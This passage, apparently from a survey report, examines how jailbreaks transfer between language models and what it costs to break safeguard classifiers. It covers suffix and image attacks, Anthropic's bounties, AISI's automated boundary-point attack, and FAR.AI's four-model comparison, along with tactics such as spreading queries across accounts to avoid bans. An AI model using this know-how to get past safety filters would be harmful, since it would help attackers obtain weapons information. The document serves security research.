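Claude 2 answered only about 8 of the 388 requests, so the suffixes would have been almost useless to an attacker who needed that model.

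### Models that resisted

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the procedure in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* and tried the suffixes on 13 open-weight models. They measured how much a suffix raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer. They used the same 25 requests used to develop the suffix, which should have favoured the attacker. Some suffixes worked on models they were not made for, but the average increase was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling.

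The six models that resisted best had all been trained with preference optimisation, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. The others had learned to refuse only through fine-tuning on example answers. To test the effect of this difference, Meade and colleagues took the version of Llama 2 7B that had no safety training and fine-tuned it on answers from the safety-trained version. The copy gave harmful answers to 0.2% of plain harmful requests, almost matching the original. But the search for a suffix succeeded on the copy within a few steps, while the original was slow and difficult to attack. The copy had apparently learned to refuse harmful requests without becoming resistant to attacks.

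Preference optimisation can't fully explain the resistance, because GPT-3.5 was also trained with it, and Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5. They found little transfer to GPT-4. The developers of the resistant models may also have put more work into safety in other ways, and a comparison of 13 finished models can't separate the effect of that work from the effect of preference optimisation.

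Developing the suffixes on resistant models did not help either. Suffixes made on either the 7B or the 13B version of Llama 2 failed on the other. Many barely worked even on the model they were made for. Three suffixes developed on Llama 2 13B raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of four percentage points, and two of the three produced no harmful answers after 24 hours of computing. The researchers think this is more computing than an average attacker has. These results cover only one attack method, and the researchers do not claim that transferable suffixes for such models are impossible to find.

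### Images that worked only where they were made

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for images that would make such a model answer many kinds of harmful requests. They used more than 40 open-weight models and treated some as targets whose weights the attacker could not see.

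With white-box access, every image worked on the model it was made for, usually after fewer than 500 steps of computation, whether or not that model had safety training. But an image made on one model did not work on any other. The team then made images on eight models at once, a method that had helped in attacks on image classifiers. Each of these images worked on all eight models but on none outside the set.

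The team found transfer only between near-copies. Four of the models started from identical components and differed only in their extra training data. An image made on one of them raised the score for harmful and helpful answers on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Further training on the same data also weakened the effect. A model trained on three passes through the data instead of one scored about 40% with the attack and about 30% without it. The attack had no effect on a model that differed only in being trained in two stages instead of one.

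Attacking eight near-copies at once brought most of the remaining ones close to the maximum score, though again not the two-stage model. An outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a closed model. If a little more training is enough to stop an image from working, the attacker may also have to start again after each update to the target.

These results look much worse for the attacker than those on image classifiers, but the task is also harder. Using an image to make a model give a long, useful answer is probably closer to making a classifier output one chosen label, and attacks of that kind rarely transferred between classifiers either.

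The earlier images failed to transfer partly because of the method used to find them. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports images that do transfer. It attributes the earlier failures to overfitting, meaning that the search had fitted each image to peculiarities of the surrogate, and gets better results by restricting the search and targeting the meaning of the answer instead of its exact words. Zou and colleagues had already seen milder overfitting with text. Success on other models rose during the first half of their search, then fell as the suffixes kept improving on the surrogates.

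### Tests from 2026

In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well 13 published attack methods transfer between models. They developed each attack on four models, one of them closed (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and tried the results on three others. The best method succeeded 43% of the time on average and the worst 4%. All three targets had open weights, so the 43% is not a success rate against closed models. A separate test, in which the attacker worked on the target directly, included closed models. The table compares the two tests for seven of the methods and three of the closed models.

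| Method | Transfer to three open models | Direct, o1-mini | Direct, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Direct, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive (automated search) | 43.4% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 35.8% | 10% | 15% | 33.5% |
| ReNeLLM (request disguised as another task) | 32.3% | 68.5% | 79.5% | 27% |
| ActorBreaker (long conversation) | 30.6% | 53% | 35.5% | 25% |
| GPTFuzzer (varied templates) | 7.8% | 9% | 1% | 64% |
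| BON (random changes to the text) | 4.1% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4% |
| CipherChat (encoded text) | 3.7% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 15.5% |

A method's transfer rate among open models is a poor guide to how well it works against a closed one. The method that transferred best between models almost never worked on the three closed models in the table, even when used on them directly. CipherChat hardly transferred, but it succeeded on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 42.5% of the time. The three closed models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now well out of date.

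Counting tokens also changes the ranking. On a small Llama model, LLM-Adaptive used about 444,000 tokens per attack and PAP about 14,000. If those figures held generally, one success on another model would take about a million tokens with LLM-Adaptive and 38,000 with PAP, despite PAP's lower success rate. An attacker who runs the surrogate at home may not care about the difference, since neither total is large.

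For a few methods, attacks worked better on the new model than on the one they were made for. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the first model is more capable or better defended, because an attack that narrowly fails there may still work on a weaker model. An attacker who moves from an open-weight model to a leading closed one will usually face a more capable or better defended model the second time.

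Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tested a closed model in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*. They asked how far someone without expertise could get by choosing well among 70 published jailbreaks. Their program tries one jailbreak on each request, records whether it worked, and gradually favours the ones that work most often. The attacker then uses these preferences, rather than any particular text, to choose jailbreaks for another model.

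Preferences learned on one open-weight model worked well against others. Attacks using preferences learned on Gemma 3 12B succeeded 87% of the time on Gemma 3 27B, two percentage points less than those using preferences learned on the 27B model itself. Attacks using preferences learned on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded between 83% and 91% of the time on four Gemma 3 models, which come from a different company. Attacks using preferences learned on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 21% of the time on Grok, xAI's closed model.

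Shukla and colleagues call the Grok test preliminary. The result varied considerably with the settings and the time of day. Their requests were often worded so technically that the open-weight models gave harmful answers to 44% of them without a jailbreak. None of the 21% on Grok can therefore be counted as successful transfer until it is compared with Grok's answers to the same requests without a jailbreak.

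The attacker's savings from using a surrogate are easier to estimate. The program learned its preferences from about 9,000 harmful requests. An attacker who sends these to a downloaded model loses no accounts. If the attacker sent them to the target instead, and the service banned an account for one in ten requests, the attacker would lose about 900 accounts. Replacing them would cost $18,000 at $20 each, or about $135 at 15 cents each.

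The highest transfer rate is between two versions of one company's model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through the company's paid interface. The model refused every plainly worded request for help with terrorism, cyberattacks, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak posted on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 then succeeded, unchanged, on 100% of the requests.

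The public jailbreak took the researchers about 15 minutes. Their own two attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes to prepare and each succeeded 99.6% of the time, so the public jailbreak saved an attacker a couple of hours at most. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Someone willing to use any capable model can use V4-Pro, so these results matter more to them than whether attacks transfer to closed models. DeepSeek could add filters to its own service, but it cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded.

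### Why some attacks transfer

Zou and colleagues suspected that suffixes transfer between models with shared ancestry. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it something like a copy of GPT-3.5, and the suffixes made on Vicuna worked best on GPT-3.5. The near-copies among the vision-language models and the two versions of DeepSeek also fit this explanation. It doesn't easily explain why the suffixes worked fairly often on PaLM 2 and Claude 1, which have no known link to Vicuna, or why suffixes didn't carry over between the two sizes of Llama 2, which share an origin.

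A broader version of the idea is that attacks transfer between models that represent text in similar ways, whatever the reason for the similarity. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested it on 20 open-weight models. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 other prompts its internal representation placed nearest to each one. The similarity of two models is then

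(neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either).

For example, if two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33. The team also tried 33 jailbreak strategies on each of 313 harmful requests, collecting ten answers from each model for every combination. They measured a jailbreak's strength on one model by its average score over the ten answers, and counted it as a success on the other if the best answer scored above 0.5.

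The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other, and no very similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also transferred well, so similarity seems to be sufficient for strong transfer but not necessary. This measure of transfer shows whether the strongest jailbreaks on one model are the most likely to work on the other, not how many work. If only ten of 10,000 attacks succeeded on the second model, but they were the ten strongest on the first, the prediction would be perfect even though the transfer rate was only 0.1%.

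Jailbreaks might transfer between similar models because of something else the models share, so Angell and colleagues deliberately made models more similar. They trained one model on a second model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The two models' representations became more alike, and jailbreaks that worked on the first model worked better on the second than before. This is close to the test that Zou and colleagues had proposed for their own hypothesis, and the result supported it.

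It also makes it harder for a defender to notice an attacker building a surrogate. Someone who trains a surrogate on a nudity filter's decisions has to send the filter pictures that it will block. A surrogate for a chatbot can be improved using only the chatbot's answers to harmless questions. The content of those questions wouldn't look suspicious, though a provider might still notice 52,000 of them from one customer. So far the evidence comes from tests in which open-weight models stood in for closed ones.

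This account can explain the Llama 2 failures because it depends on a jailbreak's strength as well as on similarity. Suffixes that hardly worked on the model they were made for were too weak to transfer. The image failures are harder to explain, because the images were very strong on the first model and nothing transferred even though the one-stage and two-stage models started out identical. Perhaps an image can exploit details of a model that comparing neighbouring prompts doesn't reveal. An attacker can adjust pixels almost continuously but can change text only by whole tokens, so a search over images has more freedom to fit one model's quirks.

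Xu and colleagues put more weight on the kind of attack. They think persuasion and disguised tasks exploit habits that nearly all language models learn, such as being helpful and continuing a text the way it began, while other attacks depend on flaws that only some models have. Their results partly support this. Persuasion, disguised tasks and long conversations transferred 30% to 36% of the time, compared with about 4% for encoded text and for random changes to spelling and layout.

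But the method with the highest transfer rate was an automated search, and two other methods built on human-designed strategies had rates of only 11% and 18%. Exploiting a common habit also doesn't always work. O1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet presumably learned to continue text like any other model, but the search that exploits this habit succeeded on them only 0% and 5% of the time. Safety training can evidently block one way of exploiting a habit without removing the habit itself.

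Shukla and colleagues found a similar exception among open-weight models. One published jailbreak worked 73% of the time on average across their 15 models but only 6% of the time on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Their program found other published jailbreaks that raised the rate on that model to 49%. A readable jailbreak may therefore work on most models but fail on the attacker's target, where a less popular one may succeed.

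The accounts overlap more than they conflict. An attack fitted closely to one model is less general, but it needs less generality to work on a close relative of that model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) notes similar disagreements among researchers on image classifiers, who variously pointed to the distribution of the data, the similarity of gradients, and fragile features that different models learn alike. Nobody can yet use any of these accounts to calculate how often a given jailbreak will work on a given closed model, so the attacker still has to try it.

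Defenders may also be able to use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether a provider could detect jailbreaks by first running each prompt through a small model and checking its response. One jailbreak made for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also worked on a model with 125 million parameters. Such a check would miss attacks that work only on the large model, and an attacker with access to that model could look for them.

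### What the transfer rates leave out

A closed model usually comes with filters that the surrogate lacks. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website seemed to block some requests before they reached the model, while the API did not, so the same suffix could work better through the API. They expected such filters to fail eventually because an attacker can search for an input that gets past both the model and the filter. That is realistic if the attacker has both the model and the filter. An attacker with only black-box access to the filter needs a second surrogate for it or has to learn about it from blocked queries.

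Suppose a jailbreak gets past the model itself on 47% of requests, and a safeguard classifier misses one in ten of those. The success rate falls to 4.7%, and the first success takes about 21 attempts on average instead of about two. Many of the failures will probably be flagged. The meaningless suffixes of 2023 are especially likely to be flagged, because an input filter can look for text that no ordinary person would write.

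Hidden filters also make the results hard to interpret. Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from their tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI might have quietly patched the models against known suffixes, and outsiders could not tell what other checks were in place. Zou and colleagues had told the companies about their results in advance and expected the published examples to stop working. A failed transfer may mean that the models differ, that a filter caught the attack, or that the developer had already seen it.

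Closed models also differ too much for one to represent the rest. In July 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood its attacks, but that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break.

Finally, the studies define success differently. Meade and colleagues checked whether the first 64 tokens of an answer were harmful, not whether they were useful, so some of the successes they counted may be worthless to an attacker. Angell and colleagues also scored usefulness, but they counted the best of ten answers, which is a realistic measure only for an attacker who asks ten times and can recognise the best reply. Someone who needs the jailbreak because they lack expertise may not be able to tell which of the ten is right.

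## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: the cost in expert hours

Outsiders can rarely study the filters around a closed model, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has invited hundreds of people to attack its own filters and published how long they took. These tests give a rough estimate of how long a jailbreak takes when the attacker has only black-box access and must get past a safeguard classifier.

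### What the classifiers check

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that run alongside the chatbot. The input classifier checks the user's message before the chatbot answers. As the chatbot writes its answer, the output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

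The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that define which topics are permitted and which are forbidden. The version about chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The team then translated and reworded them, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model generate further attacks. They trained the classifiers on all of this and on a large set of harmless messages, which keeps the classifiers from blocking too much. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and generates new training data.

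The classifiers provide most of the protection. On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's first bounty, a model without safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and ordinary safety training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

### The first bounty

In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards, and the payment rose with the number of questions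 answered.

Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with one jailbreak. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions, but none contained more than five answers as detailed as the unprotected model's. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, nearly all of it for partial results.

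The prototype was too strict to sell, since it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. One report also appeared to show a complete success, but it depended on a software fault that released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count it because the classifier itself had worked, though a real attacker could have used the fault.

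### The public demonstration

Anthropic then built a more practical version, which refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computation. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could attack a Claude model guarded by the classifiers and try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Two days into the test, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged only one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and it paid the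 four a total of $55,000.

### Hours and money per success

The public test therefore took 3,700 hours for one universal jailbreak, or 925 hours for each participant who passed all eight levels. A single success is weak evidence of the average time needed. If successes arrive at a constant average rate, one in 3,700 hours is compatible with a true average from about 660 hours to well over 100,000. The first bounty had no success in 4,720 hours, which by the same reasoning puts the average time to break the stricter prototype above roughly 1,600 hours.

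The cost is lower when measured by prize money. Anthropic paid $20,000 for the universal jailbreak and $55,000 in all, or about $15 for each hour participants spent. The first bounty paid about $20 per hour. Few security experts would work for those rates, so many participants probably wanted the challenge or the reputation, or overestimated their chances of winning. Paying everyone in the public test $100 an hour would have cost $370,000.

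But an attacker would not need to hire them all. The winning entry came from a team of two, who can't have spent more than 336 hours together in seven days, even without sleep. The 3,700 hours mostly reflect how rare people who can break the system are, not how long such a person needs. An attacker who already has the skill needs a few days or weeks of work. One who doesn't know whether they have it also faces a much larger chance of spending that time and getting nothing.

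### What a bounty leaves out

Both tests gave participants help that a criminal wouldn't have. In the first bounty, Anthropic described the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed and let them try again. In the public demonstration, an automatic grader judged each answer. A criminal without expertise would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked, which is slower and may be dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration, whereas on its normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

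Some of the successes would also have been useless to a criminal. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports in the first bounty mostly exploited the grading. Participants had reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or had obtained answers so long that some of the expected details appeared by chance.

Other differences between bounties and crime make an attack look harder than it would be for a criminal. Participants could collect their money once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to seek more. Someone with a very good jailbreak may also prefer to keep it secret. Anthropic's current scheme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, makes participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even weaknesses Anthropic has already fixed, and some skilled people will refuse those terms.

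An attacker may not need a universal jailbreak. Willison (2025) was disappointed that finding one was the goal, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap. Sharma and colleagues answer with a simplified model of a weapons project that has N steps. If the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, as their most successful participant did, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6^N, or 0.6% for ten steps. That figure applies to a beginner who needs help with all ten steps, whereas a trained chemist who needs help with only two would have a 36% chance. The model also treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but the ten questions varied widely in difficulty. The easiest was jailbroken in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four.

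### The next version

Further testing revealed two kinds of attack that the original pair of classifiers missed. Both disguised the request or the answer so that neither looked harmful alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair with one "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

That made the system harder to break but 50% more expensive to run. To save money, the team added a cheap check that reads all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final design, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot already computes while writing its answer. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

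Bounty participants tried to get each design to answer eight questions. In the table, a weakness is serious if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, and universal if it did so for all eight.

| Design | Queries by attackers | Serious weaknesses | Of which universal | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
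| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious weakness. The design refuses one ordinary request in 2,000, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. That reduction is well established because it was measured on real traffic.

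The gain in security is less certain. If the final design were as weak as the original pair, 198,000 queries would reveal an average of about 3.7 serious weaknesses, and one or none about 12% of the time. Its apparent advantage over the two classifiers in sequence could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also changed half the questions and raised the rewards between tests. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort.

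The paper also reports how long the successful attackers said they had worked. The four universal jailbreaks of the original pair took 27 hours on average, the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and finding the serious weakness in the final design took 30. At $100 an hour, that is between $2,700 and $10,000 of labour, far below the $370,000 for everyone in the public demonstration. The reported hours leave out the people who gave up.

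A jailbreak that gets past the filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% when the team put the same questions through two of the disguises. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

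### Higher prizes

Anthropic raised its top reward to $25,000 in May 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025) and later to $35,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for one prompt that got the model to answer five questions about biology. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

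Higher prizes could mean that jailbreaks are getting harder to find, but a company may also pay more because it wants more people to look, or because a more capable model makes each weakness more dangerous. The prizes are also for different tasks, and a prompt that gets answers to five questions should be easier to find than one that gets answers to ten.

### How long professionals need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. It reports how long its own experts take, which avoids adding up the hours of hundreds of people with different skills. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to get the first model to answer biological misuse requests and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. Part of the difference is that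 a publicly available jailbreak worked on the first model, while the team had to invent one for the second.

The same model can resist some kinds of misuse much better than others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the team, described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric", and a few hours' work by one practised team can't show how long a different team would need. AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

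These differences come mainly from how much work a company puts into its defences. In a public attack competition, the models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. Dedicated classifiers usually cover a few subjects, such as biological weapons, so a jailbreak that gets a model to write something offensive is weak evidence of how well the company's defences work on the subjects it worries about most.

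AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. In a newer result within the same range, AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for GPT-5.5, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

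AISI's seven hours is much less than the thousands in Anthropic's tests, but the figures are compatible. AISI's team had been breaking safeguards for two years, and the thousands of hours were the total for a crowd that included newcomers. The team's time is closer to the 27 to 100 hours that successful bounty hunters took. The evidence up to the end of 2025 suggested that a rare kind of expert would need between several hours and a few weeks of work to break the safeguards on a well-protected subject.

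### An automated attack for $330

In February 2026, AISI researchers automated most of that expert work. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds universal jailbreaks by itself, learning only whether the target blocked each query. The attack took about $330 and 660,000 queries against the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against the classifier that checks inputs to GPT-5. Each query therefore cost about a twentieth of a cent or less.

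The researchers tested the jailbreaks on biological misuse questions that the program had not seen, and scored the answers for specific technical details. Claude's average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic follow-up prompting. GPT-5's rose from 0% to 75.6%. These averages leave out queries that produced no answer, so an attacker's average score per attempt would be somewhat lower. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack of this kind that had succeeded against its classifiers.

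The attack took place in November 2025, days before Anthropic began trying its final design on Sonnet 4.5's traffic, so the $330 is probably what it cost to break an earlier version.

That price also covers only running the program, which took experts months to develop. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. Experienced engineers working only from the published description, which omits important details, still had substantial research to do. The program attacks only the classifier, so the team also used a human-written jailbreak to get past the chatbot's own refusals, although such jailbreaks are much easier to find.

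In the earlier cost formula, the development cost F is high and the cost of each further target is low. If F were $100,000, the first jailbreak would cost about as much as 1,000 hours of expert work at $100 an hour. The next would cost a few hundred dollars, as the attack on a second company's classifier did. A criminal who wants only one jailbreak would do better to find a skilled person, but an organisation that expects to break many models, or the same model after every update, could recover the investment. Transfer between models matters less here, because the attacker can run the search again on each new target.

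The biggest qualification is that both companies had exempted AISI's accounts from bans. Davies and colleagues say the search triggers many flags, and that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned.

### From single conversations to accounts

A classifier that judges each conversation separately cannot reliably stop an attacker who can send 660,000 queries. Even if it blocked 99.9% of them, 660 would get through. The company could lower the threshold for blocking, but then it would refuse more honest customers, as Anthropic's prototype did. Davies and colleagues think better classifiers can slow the attack but are unlikely to prevent it, and they recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many queries.

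Several flags on one account are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single flag. At the final design's refusal rate of 0.05%, a harmless customer who sends 1,000 requests will have an average of 0.5 blocked. If such errors fell at random, fewer than one such customer in a billion would reach ten. If one in ten of the program's queries were flagged, it would reach ten after about 100 queries. The company could ban accounts that reach ten flags without making the classifier any stricter.

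Suppose it did. A human expert working for 30 hours at the pace of Anthropic's last test would send about 3,400 queries. Anthropic counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so the expert would collect at least 170 flags and, at one account per 10 flags, lose about 17 accounts. The program would collect 66,000 flags and lose 6,600 accounts. The table adds the price of these accounts, using the two prices from earlier sections, and values the expert's time at $100 an hour.

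| Attacker | Cost without bans | Accounts lost | Total at $20 an account | Total at 15 cents an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert, 30 hours | $3,000 | 17 | $3,340 | about $3,000 |
| Automated search | $330 | 6,600 | about $132,000 | $1,320 |

If accounts are expensive, bans make the program far more expensive than the expert. If accounts cost 15 cents each, the program remains cheaper, although someone still has to open 6,600 of them without the company noticing. Bans barely affect the expert in either case, so watching accounts is mainly a defence against automated search.

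In practice, flags aren't random either. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' mistakes were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so an honest chemist may be flagged ten times in a month and lose their account. A company can review such cases by hand or verify who its scientific customers are, but both cost money.

An attacker who spreads the search over many accounts can keep each one below the limit. The company then has to recognise that queries from different accounts are part of the same search, as Blacklight tried to do for images. Attackers can learn from which queries such a check refuses, as they did with Blacklight, so the company probably has to back it with bans too.

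Monitoring also has to detect the search for a jailbreak while it is running. The finished jailbreak works on questions it was not developed on, so anyone who obtains it can open a new account and send a handful of queries, few of which the classifier will flag. By then there is no long series of blocked queries to detect, so the company has to find the jailbreak and retrain the classifier against it. AISI gave Anthropic and OpenAI at least six weeks' notice before publishing, and both have since developed defences against this particular attack.

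## FAR.AI's comparison: the price of breaking four models

Anthropic's bounties and AISI's tests used different questions, attackers and rules, so their results don't show which company's model is cheapest to break. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of breaking each. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The team had only black-box access through the companies' interfaces, so every attack also had to get past any filters the companies had placed around their models.

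### The same attacks on every model

The team collected 67 known techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. A jailbreak usually combines several techniques, and these 67 allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The team tested 1,500 combinations, of which a program picked 1,000 at random and one experienced red-teamer picked the other 500. All were static attacks, which did not change in response to the target.

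The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were for technical information that has little innocent use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half openly stated a harmful aim. With no jailbreak and ten tries per request, the team got answers to 15 of the 360 requests from Grok, one each from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, and none from Claude.

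Trying every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team worked in three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests in every domain. If it worked on at least four in a domain, they tried it on 24 new requests there, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72 in that domain. The team called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

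An automated grader checked whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the expected harmful details. The team compared the grader with human judgements of 600 answers and found that it had passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. The number of universal jailbreaks is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Two models broke and two held

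| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert's pool was half the size of the random one. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with this expert's experience could probably break either model within their first few combinations.

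Grok and Gemini were most vulnerable to the expert's attacks in nearly the same domains where they were most vulnerable to random attacks (rank correlation 0.93). The expert found no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The team also tested three slightly older models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood the attacks. Random search found fewer universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 than for its successor, so the newer Grok was not safer overall. The following month, a security company's ranking also put Claude Fable 5 at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (F5, 2026).

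### How the price is calculated

Dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found gives the averages in the table. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, though, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. Their formula multiplies four factors:

cost = c × n × k × d.

The **price per attempt (c)** depends on the lengths of the prompt and answer and on what the company charges. The first round alone took 40,000 attempts for the random combinations, so the averages above imply at most about 9 cents per attempt for Grok and 13 cents for Gemini.

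**Attempts per candidate (n).** One success doesn't show that a jailbreak is reliable. Suppose the attacker wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works on only 75% of requests, and an 80% chance of accepting one that works on 85%. That takes 103 attempts. To save money, the attacker can first screen each candidate on eight requests and drop it unless at least four succeed. If a share s of candidates passes the screen,

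n = 8 + s(103 − 8).

The screen rarely rejects good candidates. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests passes 97% of the time, while one that works on 20% passes about 6% of the time.

**Candidates tried (k).** If one candidate in 100 can pass both tests, the attacker tries 100 on average to find one. Timm and colleagues count a borderline candidate as a fraction of a success, based on its chance of passing.

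**Correction for near-duplicates (d).** The team measures how much two jailbreaks overlap by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring techniques common to every candidate. If two equally good jailbreaks use three techniques each and share two, the overlap is 2/4. They count as 1.33 distinct jailbreaks instead of two, so d = 2/1.33 = 1.5. If there is no overlap, d = 1.

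The correction makes most sense for an attacker who assembles their own collection of techniques. If ten of the 1,000 candidates in FAR.AI's pool work, an attacker picking at random is equally likely to hit one whether or not the ten are alike. But if all ten depend on one technique, an attacker whose own collection lacks it may find nothing.

As an invented example, let an attempt cost $0.05, let the attacker need 100 candidates, and let d = 1.5. Confirming every candidate on 103 requests costs

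$0.05 × 103 × 100 × 1.5 ≈ $770.

If the attacker screens first and a tenth of the candidates pass, n falls to 17.5 and the cost to

$0.05 × 17.5 × 100 × 1.5 ≈ $130.

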